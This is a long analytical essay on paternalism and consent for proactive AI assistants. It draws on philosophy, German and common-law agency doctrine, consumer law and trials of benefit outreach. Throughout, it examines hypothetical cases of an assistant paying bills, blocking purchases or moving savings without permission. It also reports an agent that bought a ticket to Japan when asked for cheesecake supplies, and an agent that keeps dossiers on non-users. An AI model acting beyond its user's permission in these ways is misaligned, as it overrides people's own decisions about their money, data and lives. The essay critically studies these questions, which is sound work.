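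Dworkin replies that warning labels, calorie counts on menus and opt-out rules count as manipulation only if the word covers nearly everything. Being open about a default also helps answer the charge of manipulation. He cites a study of end-of-life care by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which a default had just as much effect when people were told that it had been chosen because defaults usually influence decisions. This is one study in an unusual setting, but it suggests that designers can explain why they chose a default without making it much less effective. An agent could write, "I'll move $200 on Friday unless you say no. I've set it up this way because people tend to leave things as they are."

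### When asking is paternalistic

Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic*, argues that an agent could not avoid paternalism by asking every time. People often do not want to choose, and an institution that makes them do so overrides their wishes and uses up their limited attention. His example is a taxi driver who asks a passenger which route to take to the airport. The passenger took the taxi partly to avoid having to know, so Sunstein calls the question a small mental tax. Some people pay others to choose for them, and an institution is being paternalistic if it insists that they choose because it thinks choosing is good for them. Sunstein makes an exception for questions that people can decline in favour of a default, since these steer people towards choosing but leave them free not to.

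This is a good argument against pestering users, but it does not show that asking is no better than acting. Suppose a user says, "Just put me on the cheapest electricity tariff", and the agent lists five tariffs and refuses to continue until she picks one, because it thinks people ought to engage with their finances. That meets all three of Dworkin's conditions, but most questions from an agent don't. An agent usually asks because it does not know what the user wants, and the user can normally ignore the question. Ruth has never handed over the decision about food benefits, so asking her does not override any choice she has made.

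### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein has extended his argument to AI with the idea of a "choice engine". People tell it something about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. A laptop buyer might ask for a machine under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. Choice engines don't have to use AI, but AI could tailor the advice to each person, which would help where a single nudge suits some people and harms others.

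Sunstein sees the main benefit as correcting present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to one's own future. He cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers gave $1.00 of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4%, only as much weight as $0.16 to $0.39 of the purchase price. A choice engine could show such a buyer what each car would cost over five years.

Choice engines can be paternalistic to different degrees. One that offers a menu of suitable pension plans need not be paternalistic. A recommendation or an easily changed default would presumably be mildly paternalistic. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it puts real obstacles in the way of bad choices, such as "are you sure you want to?" queries or extra clicks. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every plan except the one it rates best, or makes the others extremely hard to choose.

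He also warns that an engine relying on a few cues such as age and income may misjudge people, that language models show some human biases, and that a self-interested designer could exploit users' weaknesses instead of correcting them. When he asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques and some remarks on ethics.

Sunstein (2026) claims in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can improve welfare while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of these engines is their effectiveness. If the advice is nearly always better than users' own judgement, they may stop overriding it, even though they remain free to do so. So far this is a prediction, though a plausible one.

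Choice engines are easy to defend partly because the user, like the laptop buyer, asks a question and states the criteria. A proactive agent often infers both the need and the criteria, so Sunstein's case supports such an agent best when it only makes a recommendation.

### What the Google DeepMind report recommends

Gabriel and colleagues approach paternalism through medicine, where respect for autonomy explains what is wrong with a doctor who decides everything for the patient. They suggest that developers borrow the model of shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes knowledge of their own circumstances and values, and they decide together. An assistant built this way would take its user's feedback into account, so it would be less likely to "paternalistically" make decisions that conflict with the user's own idea of their preferences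 or well-being.

The report recommends against simply doing what users seem to want, because a person's clicks and purchases may reveal a short-term wish that works against a long-term one. How far an assistant should look beyond this behavior depends on what well-being is. If well-being means getting what one would want after full information and careful thought, an assistant must try to work out what that would be. If some things, such as health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, an assistant has a reason to promote them against a user's wishes, which leaves much more room for paternalism. The report does not settle how to balance short-term wishes against long-term well-being. Two years later, *Positive Alignment* (2026) still treated as unresolved when an AI system might acceptably resist a user's stated preferences to help them flourish, and who has the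 standing to define flourishing.

### Four actions classified

Ruth's electricity bill of $84 is due tomorrow, and she has paid every earlier bill by hand. She evidently wants her bills paid, so a reminder serves her own goal and is not paternalistic. If the assistant pays without permission, it makes a decision about her money, but it changes only how she reaches her goal. This is weak paternalism at most, and the more serious complaint is that the assistant went beyond what she allowed. But if she is withholding payment because the meter reading is wrong, paying the bill overrides her decision.

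Blocking a late-night purchase is the clearest case of paternalism among the four. Suppose a man tries to buy a $400 coat at one in the morning. Pausing the order to check that he means it, and that nobody else has his phone, is soft paternalism. Continuing to block it after he confirms is hard paternalism. The agent is correcting his means if it blocks the order because the coat would leave him short for Friday's rent, which he wants to pay, but it is overriding his ends if it does so because it has concluded that nobody needs a third coat. If he had told the agent last month to block purchases after midnight, the block would raise the question of consent instead.

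Whether booking a medical check-up for someone is paternalistic depends largely on what the person has said. Suppose a woman of 52 has not seen a doctor for four years. Suggesting a check-up leaves the decision with her, while booking one forces her to cancel if she does not want it and gives a clinic information about her. If she has written "must book a check-up" in her notes three months in a row, booking serves her own goal and resembles libertarian paternalism, provided she can cancel easily. Without such evidence, an agent that books the check-up has decided that health should matter more to her than it seems to. If she has avoided doctors because she would rather not know whether she is ill, booking is strong paternalism.

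An agent that moves a user's spare cash into savings has to judge that the cash is spare, but she may be keeping $2,000 for a roof repair that she arranged by phone. If the agent announces the transfer in advance and she can take the money back at once, the transfer is libertarian paternalism, similar to automatic pension enrolment, whether or not it leaves her better off. If the account locks the money away for a year, the transfer is no longer libertarian, because she can't easily undo it. She also hasn't agreed to the transfer, unlike employees in Save More Tomorrow, a scheme Thaler and Sunstein include in their discussion of nudges, who commit in advance to putting part of their future pay rises into a pension.

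### Questions for a reviewer

1. What could the person do before the act that they can no longer do, or can do only with effort?
2. Had they agreed to acts of this kind, or did they not know about this one?
3. Was the act for their good, for someone else's, or for the company's?
4. Which of their goals did it serve, and what is the evidence that they hold it?
5. Did the agent correct a mistake about facts, or did it disagree with them about what matters?
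6. Could a message have corrected the mistake in time?
7. Would the agent's approach still have worked if it had explained what it was doing and why?
8. Once the person had understood and answered, did the agent accept the answer?
9. If the agent insisted on a choice, had the person already asked it to choose?

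## Establishing whether the person has consented

If Ruth has consented to an act, it is not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, and she has little reason to complain that her assistant overstepped. But "she agreed" can mean several things, some much weaker than others. An agent might rely on any of these five grounds, listed from the strongest reason for acting to the weakest.

| Ground | What it would look like for Ruth | What it can justify |
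|---|---|---|
| A specific yes | She reads the finished application for food benefits and tells the assistant to send it | Sending that application, as she saw it |
| Standing permission | Months ago she wrote, "Apply for anything I'm entitled to" | Applications of the kind she had in mind, including some she has never heard of |
| Consent implied by conduct | She opens the half-finished form and uploads the rent letter it asks for | The obvious next step, such as attaching the letter |
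| Presumed consent | She has said nothing, but the assistant estimates that she would agree | Only what cannot wait until she can answer |
| Approval after the event | The assistant applies, tells her, and she says she is pleased | Leaving the application in place |

### How a specific yes can fail

Approval of a specific action covers only that action, on the terms the person saw. If Ruth approves a train ticket at $40 and the price rises to $95 before the assistant pays, she has not approved the purchase. The approval must also come from Ruth herself, so it doesn't count if her grandson picks up her phone and taps "yes".

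The person may also have agreed with very little thought. Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, worries in the university's *AI agents* (2025) that people will end up "simply rubber-stamping decisions". He calls this the question of "Who speaks first?", because someone who agrees to an agent's suggestion may only be confirming what sounded plausible. A proactive agent nearly always speaks first. This alone doesn't invalidate consent, since patients can consent to operations that their surgeons propose, but it is a reason to give little weight to a yes that arrives two seconds after a 400-word message.

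Agents also accept terms set by others. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* asks who really consents when the software clicks the button. Ruth's yes to a train ticket presumably covers the ordinary conditions of sale, which she would not have read anyway. It probably does not cover a subscription that renews automatically, or permission to sell her address.

### Interpreting permissions and conduct

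A standing permission covers acts the person did not foresee, so somebody has to interpret it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who hold power on behalf of others are permitted to use it for fewer purposes than they could. An assistant may be able to take out a loan in Ruth's name without having the authority to do so.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, allows an agent some discretion, because the agent's authority includes what the agent reasonably understands it to include at the time. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant something to send and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant chooses FedEx overnight at $150 over UPS at $100 and the Postal Service at $75. The employer may dislike the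 price, but the instruction left the choice of courier open. The paper also describes an AI agent that was supposed to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead bought a ticket to Japan, which nobody could reasonably think the instruction allowed.

By the same test, "Apply for anything I'm entitled to" covers a heating grant and probably food benefits. It's much less clear that it covers a subsidised loan, because Ruth would have to repay it. Permissions also go out of date. If she gave this one in January and then in June received a demand to repay $900, the assistant should check that she still means it.

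People can also agree without saying anything. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for an injection has consented to it, and Ruth does something similar when she uploads her rent letter to the form. But agents may easily read too much into behaviour. Suppose Ruth has approved twelve refund claims, one at a time. An agent could use those approvals to predict that she would approve a thirteenth, but she has done nothing to express agreement to it. Failing to object would be even weaker evidence of agreement, unless she knew what the agent was about to do and could easily have stopped it.

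Courts may hold people to acts they never agreed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which can be express or implied, from ostensible authority. Ostensible authority arises when a person's words or conduct lead a third party to believe that an agent may act for them, and the third party reasonably relies on that belief. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant write to her landlord from her own address for a year, and the assistant then accepts a rent increase without asking her. The landlord might be able to hold her to it. This rule protects the landlord, who could not have known that the assistant lacked her permission. It does not show that Ruth consented, and the company behind the assistant should not use it as an excuse.

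### Why a prediction is not an agreement

Suppose the assistant has good reason to think there is a 95% chance that Ruth would agree to something. That is strong evidence about her wishes, but she still hasn't agreed. Similarly, if a neighbour takes a man's car from his drive without asking, the man hasn't lent it to him, even if the neighbour correctly guessed that he would have said yes.

The difference matters in practice because, if the assistant asks, Ruth can refuse, attach a condition ("not until I've spoken to my sister") or learn something new.

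The best argument for letting an agent rely on accurate predictions instead of consent is that, if consent matters because it lets people's own wishes decide what happens to them, an agent that predicts those wishes very accurately can achieve the same thing without interrupting them. Waiting for people to say yes can even serve their wishes worse. It probably did in Massachusetts, where some people who had never chosen to be uninsured went without free insurance because they hadn't named a plan.

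This reply is convincing for people who cannot answer, but weaker for people who can, because asking them is usually the easiest way to check the prediction. It also leaves out the possibility that people care about who decides as well as about what they get. Some will not mind the agent deciding, and they can say so in advance: "If you're nearly certain I'd want it, it costs under $20 and I can reverse it, go ahead." This gives the agent a standing permission, and the agent then uses its prediction only to decide whether a particular act is covered. That seems a better use of accurate predictions than treating them as consent.

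### Approval after the event

Unlike presumed consent, approval given afterwards is actual agreement. But it comes too late to justify the decision to act, because an agent that goes ahead expecting approval is relying on a prediction.

Later approval can still settle who owes what. Under section 177 in the German Civil Code's *Agency and authority*, a contract made in another person's name without authority binds that person only if they approve it afterwards. If the other party asks them to decide and they do not answer within two weeks, the law treats their silence as a refusal.

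American law is less consistent. Courts have enforced a man's promise to pay the neighbour who had looked after his escaped bull, but not a father's promise to pay a stranger who had nursed his adult son. Section 86 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, was an attempt to bring order to such cases, as CALI's *The Material Benefit Rule* discusses. Under that section, a promise made in recognition of a benefit already received is binding to the extent necessary to prevent injustice, which leaves judges considerable discretion.

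The German rule on silence is a good one for designers to copy. An agent that writes "I've booked the hotel" and hears nothing has not received approval. Even a user who replies "fine" may not have wanted the booking, since she may only be avoiding a $60 cancellation fee. An agent that learned from such answers would overestimate how welcome its bookings are. If she seems pleased, the agent can ask whether it may do the same next time.

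### The uninvited helper in German law

The Roman legal doctrine of *negotiorum gestio* covered people who looked after someone else's affairs without being asked. *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) traces it to social duties among friends and between patrons and their clients. A typical helper repaired a dilapidated house while its owner was away. At first the doctrine let owners claim for damage caused by mismanagement and for anything the helper had acquired on their behalf. Later, it also let helpers claim their expenses.

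Many European legal systems still have versions of the doctrine, but they differ widely. Austrian law starts from the principle that interfering in another person's affairs is normally wrong, while German law gives the doctrine a very broad scope. The German rules are in sections 677 to 687 of the Civil Code, under the title *Agency without specific authorisation*.

These rules apply to anyone who conducts business for another person without instructions or any other right to do so. The helper must serve that person's interests in view of their real or presumed will. Although the rules give legal weight to presumed consent, the helper must still notify the person as soon as feasible and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for their decision.

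The helper can reclaim expenses if stepping in matched both the person's interest and their real or presumed will. Otherwise, unless the person ratifies what the helper did, they have to hand back only what they gained, which may be nothing. Jansen adds that a careful but mistaken assessment of the person's situation has never been enough to earn repayment. So if an agent's prediction about a user was wrong, the company probably couldn't recover its costs by showing that the agent's predictions are right 95% of the time.

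If the person did not want the help and the helper should have realised this, the helper must also pay for any resulting damage, even if they did the work faultlessly. However, a helper who tries to avert danger is liable only for deliberate harm and gross negligence. The code allows helpers to disregard the person's wishes only in narrow cases, such as when the person would otherwise fail to pay legally required maintenance on time.

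A person who has been given instructions must still ask before departing from them. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, under the title *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, allows someone who has accepted a task to depart from their instructions if they can assume that the person who gave them would approve on knowing the facts. But they must first tell that person and wait for an answer, unless waiting is dangerous.

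It is unsettled how courts will apply any of this to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that legal agency requires both sides to agree, and that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to act under anyone's control. A court would presumably treat the company that runs the assistant as the helper.

### The common law's reluctance, and its exceptions

England, the United States and other common-law countries have no general doctrine of this kind. Hunter's *Necessitous Intervention with Special Reference to Preservation of Property* contrasts the Roman rule, which entitled a volunteer who acted in good faith for an absent friend to repayment, with English common law, which refused it. In 1886, for instance, the English Court of Appeal turned down a man who had paid a premium, without being asked, to stop a life insurance policy from lapsing and wanted a claim on the policy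 in return.

Woodward's *The Law Of Quasi Contracts* gives an American example from 1822. A farmer named Jackson moved his neighbour Bartholomew's stack of wheat out of the path of a fire, then sued him for payment and lost. Courts presumed that people who save property in an emergency do so for nothing, and no evidence could have overturned that presumption. The rule stops people from creating debts by doing work nobody asked for, such as washing a stranger's windows, though it seems harsh on Jackson.

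The exceptions mostly concern emergencies. *Restitution and the Rescue of Life* lists doctors who give emergency aid, people who supply necessaries, those who save ships or cargo at sea, people who carry out someone else's legal duty, and agents of necessity. The traditional agent of necessity was a ship's master in a distant port who had to sell or repair something and could not reach the owner in time. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that this authority does not depend on the owner's consent.

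In English law, necessity justifies acting without a person's consent if the helper cannot practicably communicate with them and a reasonable person would do the same in their best interests. A passer-by who drags a man out of the path of a car commits no wrong, though he normally cannot charge for the help. Necessity does not justify going against the person's known wishes, or intervening when someone better placed is willing to act. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient should do only what cannot reasonably wait until the patient wakes up.

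American writers drew a similar line for property. According to *The Plaintiff An Appropriate Intervenor*, saving another person's property may count as a duty if the danger is so imminent that the helper probably cannot warn the owner in time. An agent that can message the user in a second will rarely meet that condition, unless the user does not see the message.

### Paying Ruth's insurance while she is in hospital

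Suppose Ruth is in hospital after a fall and her phone is at home. Her home contents insurance will lapse on Thursday unless someone pays the $180 renewal. She has paid it herself every year for six years. Her AI assistant, which has permission only to track her bills, has messaged her for three days without an answer. The company that runs the assistant pays the insurer and asks Ruth to repay the $180 when she comes home.

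Under the German rules, the company has a good case. Six renewals in a row are strong evidence of her presumed will, the messages were an attempt to notify her, and waiting any longer would have left her without cover. She would probably have to repay the $180.

Now suppose she had arranged cheaper insurance by telephone the week before. The payment then goes against her real will, and the company can reclaim only what she gained from it, which may be nothing if the new policy covers everything. If an email confirming the new policy was in her inbox, the company should have realised this, and it would also owe her compensation for any loss. The company might argue that the more lenient rule applies because it was averting danger, but this is debatable, since a lapsed policy causes no damage by itself.

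In England or the United States, the company would have no claim by default. The 1886 insurance case is similar. The company could argue that it was an agent of necessity, because it could not reach Ruth and a prudent person would have paid. But courts apply that exception narrowly, and a judge might ask why nobody rang her sister or the hospital. The company would probably lose its $180 unless Ruth chose to repay it.

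The case changes again if the assistant can pay from Ruth's bank account and does. The company then doesn't need to claim anything from her, because it has already spent her money. Ruth has to notice the payment, object to it and perhaps sue. Common-law courts protect people from unwanted help largely by refusing to make them pay for it, and an agent with access to the bank account bypasses that protection. A designer could ask whether the company would have advanced its own money and relied on Ruth to repay it. If not, the company probably isn't sure enough of her wishes to spend her money.

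The application for food benefits is a simpler case. Ruth is at home and reads her messages, so the assistant can ask her. The benefit might be worth far more to her than $180, but as Jansen explains, nobody has to tolerate interference in their affairs just because it is useful.

### Helpers who profit

A helper who stands to gain has a reason to overestimate how welcome the help will be. Consumer law has long dealt with sellers who send people things they never ordered and then demand payment. Under section 241a of the *German Civil Code* (2002), a business gains no claim against a consumer by supplying goods or services the consumer did not order. In the United States, anyone who receives unordered merchandise by post may keep it as a gift. Under European Union law, a consumer's failure to respond to an unsolicited delivery does not count as consent.

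These rules fit some agents better than others. If the company behind Ruth's assistant signs her up for its own credit monitoring service and sends a bill, the company looks much like a traditional seller of unordered services. But if the assistant orders a toaster from a shop in her name, the shop has received an order, so the toaster isn't unsolicited. Ruth would have to argue that the assistant had no authority to buy it.

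Other helpers sell information. In *BGH, Urteil vom 23 September 1999*, a professional heir-finder saw a German court's advertisement for the heirs to an estate and identified a man and his sister. He told the man about the inheritance and offered him the details for 20% of his share, plus tax. The man refused, traced the estate himself from what he had already heard, and received almost €50,000. The heir-finder sued for his 20% and lost in three courts.

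The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that the heir-finder had been trying to sell his findings and so took the usual risk that the customer would say no. If unrequested information created a debt, an heir might also owe money to every heir-finder who traced the same estate. *Jurisdiction*, a page by the heir-finders' association VDEE, says the court confirmed in 2006 that heir-finders can charge only under an agreement with the heir.

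An assistant that finds unclaimed benefits and keeps a percentage would be doing much the same work as the heir-finder. But the heir-finder had to ask for his money, while an assistant with access to the person's bank account could deduct its fee without asking. Its maker should therefore get specific consent to the fee, separate from any permission to look for benefits.

Even a specific yes is weak evidence of consent if the seller designs the question to produce it. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of using confusing screens to enrol millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent, and of making it hard to cancel. The case went to trial in September 2025. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) recounts that the two sides settled on the fourth day. Amazon agreed to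 pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and the FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that neither the company nor the two executives the FTC had also sued admitted guilt. Amazon maintained that it works hard to make joining and leaving simple.

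The terms are a fair guide to what real consent requires. Amazon must get express, informed consent. It must disclose the price, the dates of charges and whether the membership renews automatically, and let people cancel by the method they used to join. It must also offer a clear button for declining, and can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping." An agent can ask a question that is loaded in the same way. If it asks, "Shall I protect your savings, or would you rather leave them at risk?", a yes is poor evidence that the user agreed to open the account the agent planned to open.

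In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) found that most people reject predictive shopping, in which a company buys things for them based on a prediction of what they would buy, but a sizeable minority would accept it. He asked about 500 Americans to imagine a bookseller that knew which books they would buy, sent them those books and charged their card, with refunds for any they returned. If joining were voluntary, 41% said they would enrol, while 29% approved of the seller enrolling people automatically, without their explicit consent.

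The gap between these figures is relevant to whether a good prediction can replace consent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of the sample would have chosen to join but did not approve of a seller that enrolled people without asking. So an agent that identified every willing customer and enrolled only those customers would still be using a method that more than a quarter of them did not approve of.

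The survey had a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. The gap was smaller for household goods such as soap, with 38% saying they would have signed up for a home monitor that reordered goods as they ran out and 31% approving of one that did so without explicit consent. In a smaller, informal survey of university students, 69% approved of the monitor even without consent. People seem to mind a lack of consent less when the purchases are routine. These answers are more than a decade old and concern hypothetical products, so people who use agents every day may well feel differently.

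### People who never agreed to the agent

Ruth can give her assistant permission to read her mail, but other people wrote much of it. Her sister's messages may mention an illness, a debt or a quarrel with a neighbour. The sister knew that Ruth would read them but may not know that the assistant exists.

Requiring an agent to get every sender's consent before reading a message would be unreasonable. Secretaries have long opened their employers' letters, and anyone who writes to a friend accepts that the friend may show the letter to someone who helps with the paperwork. If the assistant reads the sister's email to find out when her train arrives, it uses the message roughly as she intended.

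Building a record of the sister is different, because Ruth's choice to share information is not her sister's consent. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that Muse keeps files, updated hourly, on the people its users mention, including people who do not use it. Meta replied that users choose what to share about others. Ruth can delete the assistant if she dislikes what it infers about her, but people outside the service have no way to opt out (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*). Presumed consent is also a weaker ground here, because the agent's only information about the sister is what she wrote to one person. The safest course is to keep only what Ruth's task requires and infer nothing further about the sister.

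Passing information on needs more care than reading it. An application for food benefits may require Ruth to list who shares her meals and what they earn. If a nephew eats with her most evenings, the form could reveal his income to a government agency. Ruth may have to disclose this if she applies, but she can speak to him first or decide that the benefit is not worth it. If the assistant fills in his earnings from an old email and sends the form unasked, Ruth can do neither, and her nephew has no chance to object.

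Ruth cannot consent for other people either. She can let the assistant accept invitations for her, but it can't promise that her sister will come too without the sister's agreement. It should ask the sister first and say that it is asking on Ruth's behalf.

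## Choosing between telling, helping and acting

An assistant with no permission to apply for food benefits in Ruth's name can still tell her about them and offer to help. Public agencies and charities have the same two options when people leave a benefit unclaimed, and agencies can sometimes also pay people who never applied. Researchers have compared telling people about a benefit with helping them apply in randomised trials, including one with people much like Ruth.

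### Telling and helping in Pennsylvania

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who had Medicaid but did not receive SNAP. The two programmes have similar income limits, so most of these people probably qualified for food benefits. The researchers randomly split them into three equal groups.

One group received nothing. A second received a letter in which the head of the state's human services department told them that they might qualify and that older Pennsylvanians on the programme got an average of $119 a month, and gave them a number to call. Most of those who had not called after eight weeks also received a postcard. A third group received nearly the same letter and postcard, but with the number of a charity, Benefits Data Trust. Its staff asked callers about their circumstances, filled in the form, explained which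 documents the state would want, submitted the application and handled later queries. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

| | No contact | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied within nine months | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
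| Share of those enrolled who got only $16 a month | 19% | 31% | 37% |
| Outreach cost per extra person enrolled | – | $20 | $60 |

The offer of help did not persuade more people to call, but 60% of callers with help applied, compared with 31% of those who had to deal with the state by themselves. The state accepted about three-quarters of applications in every group, so help seems to have worked mainly by getting more people to apply. It also drew in some people who were not very keen. Rejected applicants who had been offered help were more likely to have withdrawn or missed an appointment, and less likely to have been ineligible, than those in the group that heard nothing.

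Changing the wording of the letter made little difference, but leaving out the postcard lowered the share of people who enrolled from 11% to 9%. Most of the gap between the groups remained after 23 months, so the outreach did more than speed up applications from people who would soon have applied anyway.

### Who responded and who did not

The people who enrolled because of outreach were less needy than those who enrolled without any contact. The falling average payment in the table shows that they were somewhat better off, because SNAP pays more to people with lower incomes. They also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language.

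This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument that hassle keeps out people with little to gain, but hassle may also keep out people with a lot to gain. About 70% of the people who were sent a letter never called, and they were needier than the callers. Their medical care had cost an average of $13,656 in the previous year, compared with $7,316 for callers, and they would probably have qualified for larger food payments. Most of them presumably received the letter, since the post office returned fewer than 1%. But to benefit, they had to open it, read it and call, which is harder for someone who is ill or overwhelmed. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think the hassle of applying may deter many people in great need whom this kind of outreach does not reach. If so, the letters mostly brought in people with little to gain.

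### Whether the outreach did good

Higher enrolment is not always an improvement, because the public pays for the benefits and for processing the applications. In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model, whether it is an improvement depends on whether people correctly judge the value of applying. If they do, a person who applies only because of a letter must have been close to indifferent beforehand, so she gains almost nothing while the public bears the cost. If people underestimate what they would get, the letter corrects that mistake and they can gain a lot.

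The researchers estimated the size of the mistake by comparing the value of applying with the value of the time it takes. A person who qualifies for more than the minimum gets $178 a month on average, or $6,408 over the three years before renewal. With a 75% chance of acceptance, applying is worth about $4,800. An application takes about five hours, which they value at $75. Someone who doesn't apply must therefore underestimate the benefit by about 98%, as though the chance of success were below 2%. For someone entitled to only $16 a month, applying is worth $432 and the implied underestimate is 83%.

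On these figures, every dollar the government spends because of the letters is worth 89 cents to the people who receive the benefits. A result below a dollar is normal for a programme that redistributes money. The value is 93 cents for people entitled to larger payments but just over 50 cents for those on the minimum, because processing an application costs $267 however small the benefit. The outreach would have done more good if it had reached needier people. Even so, *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the outreach may be a cost-effective way to help people on low incomes, compared with other programmes.

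The weakest step is the assumption that time is the only burden of applying. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo acknowledge that people may instead understand the benefit but feel stigma or some other burden as bad as losing about $4,700. They find this less plausible, and for most people they are probably right. But if Ruth has told her sister that she will not take food money from the government, the model would treat her refusal as an enormous mistake about her chances. An agent that reasoned similarly would find mistakes wherever people acted on values it had left out.

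### Why some letters work and others do nothing

Letters about the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers, have had much more varied results. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax agency, the IRS, to write to 35,050 Californians who had filed a tax return and appeared to qualify for the credit, but had not claimed it and had ignored a first notice. To claim, they had to check some conditions on a one-page worksheet, sign it and post it in a stamped envelope.

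Of these people, 22% did so, a high share for a group that had ignored the same offer a few months earlier. Everybody in the trial received a letter, so the most useful evidence comes from comparing versions of the letter. A simpler layout and a shorter worksheet raised the response from 14% to 23%, and stating the maximum credit in the headline raised it to 31%. Telling people that the form was quick, or that they would not be penalised for honest errors, made no difference.

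Simplification especially helped low earners with children. But overall, people claimed only about $4 million of the $26 million on offer. The 22% who replied collected only about 15% of the money, so they must have been owed less on average than those who did not reply. The pattern in Pennsylvania was similar.

*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six trials in California that tested letters and text messages, formal and informal designs, government and charity senders, estimates of the credit, and directions to free help. None of these increased the number of households that filed a tax return or claimed the credit. In three of the trials, the samples were large enough to rule out an effect of even half a percentage point. Yet people had noticed the messages. In one trial, about 10% of the texts led somebody to open the link, and slightly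 more did when the text included an estimate of that household's credit.

Linos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the size of the task. Bhargava and Manoli's participants had already filed a return and only had to sign a worksheet. Most of the people Linos and colleagues hoped to reach had to file a whole tax return, which many low earners are not otherwise required to do. The free help removed little of that work, because people still had to find a centre, gather their documents and turn up when it was open.

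There are other possible reasons. A quarter of the people who did not file were entitled to $300 or less, some people may have mistaken an offer of free money for a scam, and immigrant families may have feared drawing attention to themselves. Poor targeting probably explains some of the results too, since four of the trials used a marketing database that included many people who would have filed anyway. But it cannot explain all of them, because the results were the same in one trial that included only households that had not filed for three years and in two others that used welfare and earnings records to select people who appeared to qualify.

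A later set of trials fits the explanation about the size of the task. In *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up*, Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2025) contacted low-income Californians about pandemic payments and an expanded child tax credit, which together could be worth over $3,000 to a family. Most of the messages pointed people to a simplified online form instead of a full return. This time the messages had some effect. An email, for example, raised the share who submitted the form within a week from 0.4% to 2.4%. That share is still small, but each extra return cost only about 15 cents because emails are so cheap.

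The 2025 paper also tested three ways of offering help by phone. One group received a text with a helpline number, another was invited to reply "yes" for a call, and a third was told that staff would call unless they declined. Only 72 households in the second group, or 0.6%, asked for a call. Staff called 12,171 households in the third group and spoke to 9% of them. The third group started more returns than the helpline group but did not submit significantly more. Each extra return cost $1,057 with staff calls, compared with $142 with the helpline.

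Software could make such calls much more cheaply, because most of the expense was wages, but it's not clear that more people would answer. Very few people asked for a call and very few refused one, so silence may not show whether someone wants a call.

### Reducing enrolment to a tick in a box

An institution can make a task smaller instead of explaining it or helping with it. *Reducing Administrative Barriers Increases Take-up of Subsidized Health Insurance Coverage* (Ericson, Layton and colleagues) tested this with the Massachusetts marketplace for subsidised health insurance. Enrolment rose by 4.3% among people sent a generic reminder letter, 7.6% among those sent a personalised one and 10.5% among those who could enrol by ticking a box, according to the final results quoted in Anderson's *Admin burden and cash barriers* (2025).

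The tick-box did best, but a good letter achieved more than two-thirds as much. The gains were concentrated among people who qualified for a plan with no monthly premium. Everyone else had to set up a payment after enrolling. That step may have put them off, but so may the premium itself.

An assistant could easily make the same mistake. If it fills in nine pages of a form but leaves the user to find a bank number, print the form and post it, she may be no more likely to finish than if it had only reminded her.

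The 2018 version of Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's paper describes a trial by Schanzenbach that compared two levels of help with applying for food benefits. A tax preparation firm in California offered the help to clients who had expressed interest. In some offices, staff interviewed the client in detail, filled in the application and filed it. In others, they helped fill in the form, but the client had to file it. Clients were more likely to apply when the staff did everything, though some of the difference may be due to the interview rather than the filing.

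### Paying people who never applied

In December 2024, the IRS (2024) announced that it would pay people who had failed to claim the 2021 Recovery Rebate Credit, which was for those who had missed one or more of the government's pandemic stimulus payments. As many as one million taxpayers would share about $2.4 billion, up to $1,400 each, according to Fortune (2024). The commissioner, Danny Werfel, said the agency had found the unclaimed credits in its own data and was paying them automatically "to minimize headaches".

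The people who qualified had filed a 2021 tax return but left the line for the credit blank or entered $0. Most were due to receive the money by late January 2025. One family told Fortune (2025) that the $4,200 they received was "a pleasant surprise".

Letters and phone help could not have matched this, because the payments did not depend on anyone opening an envelope. The conditions for acting were also unusually favourable. The agency already had each person's tax return and had issued the earlier stimulus payments itself, so it could work out what it owed without anyone making a new statement. A blank line on a complicated return is also much more likely to be an oversight than a refusal of $1,400. But if the agency paid somebody by mistake, it might demand the money back, which for a poor household can be worse than never receiving it.

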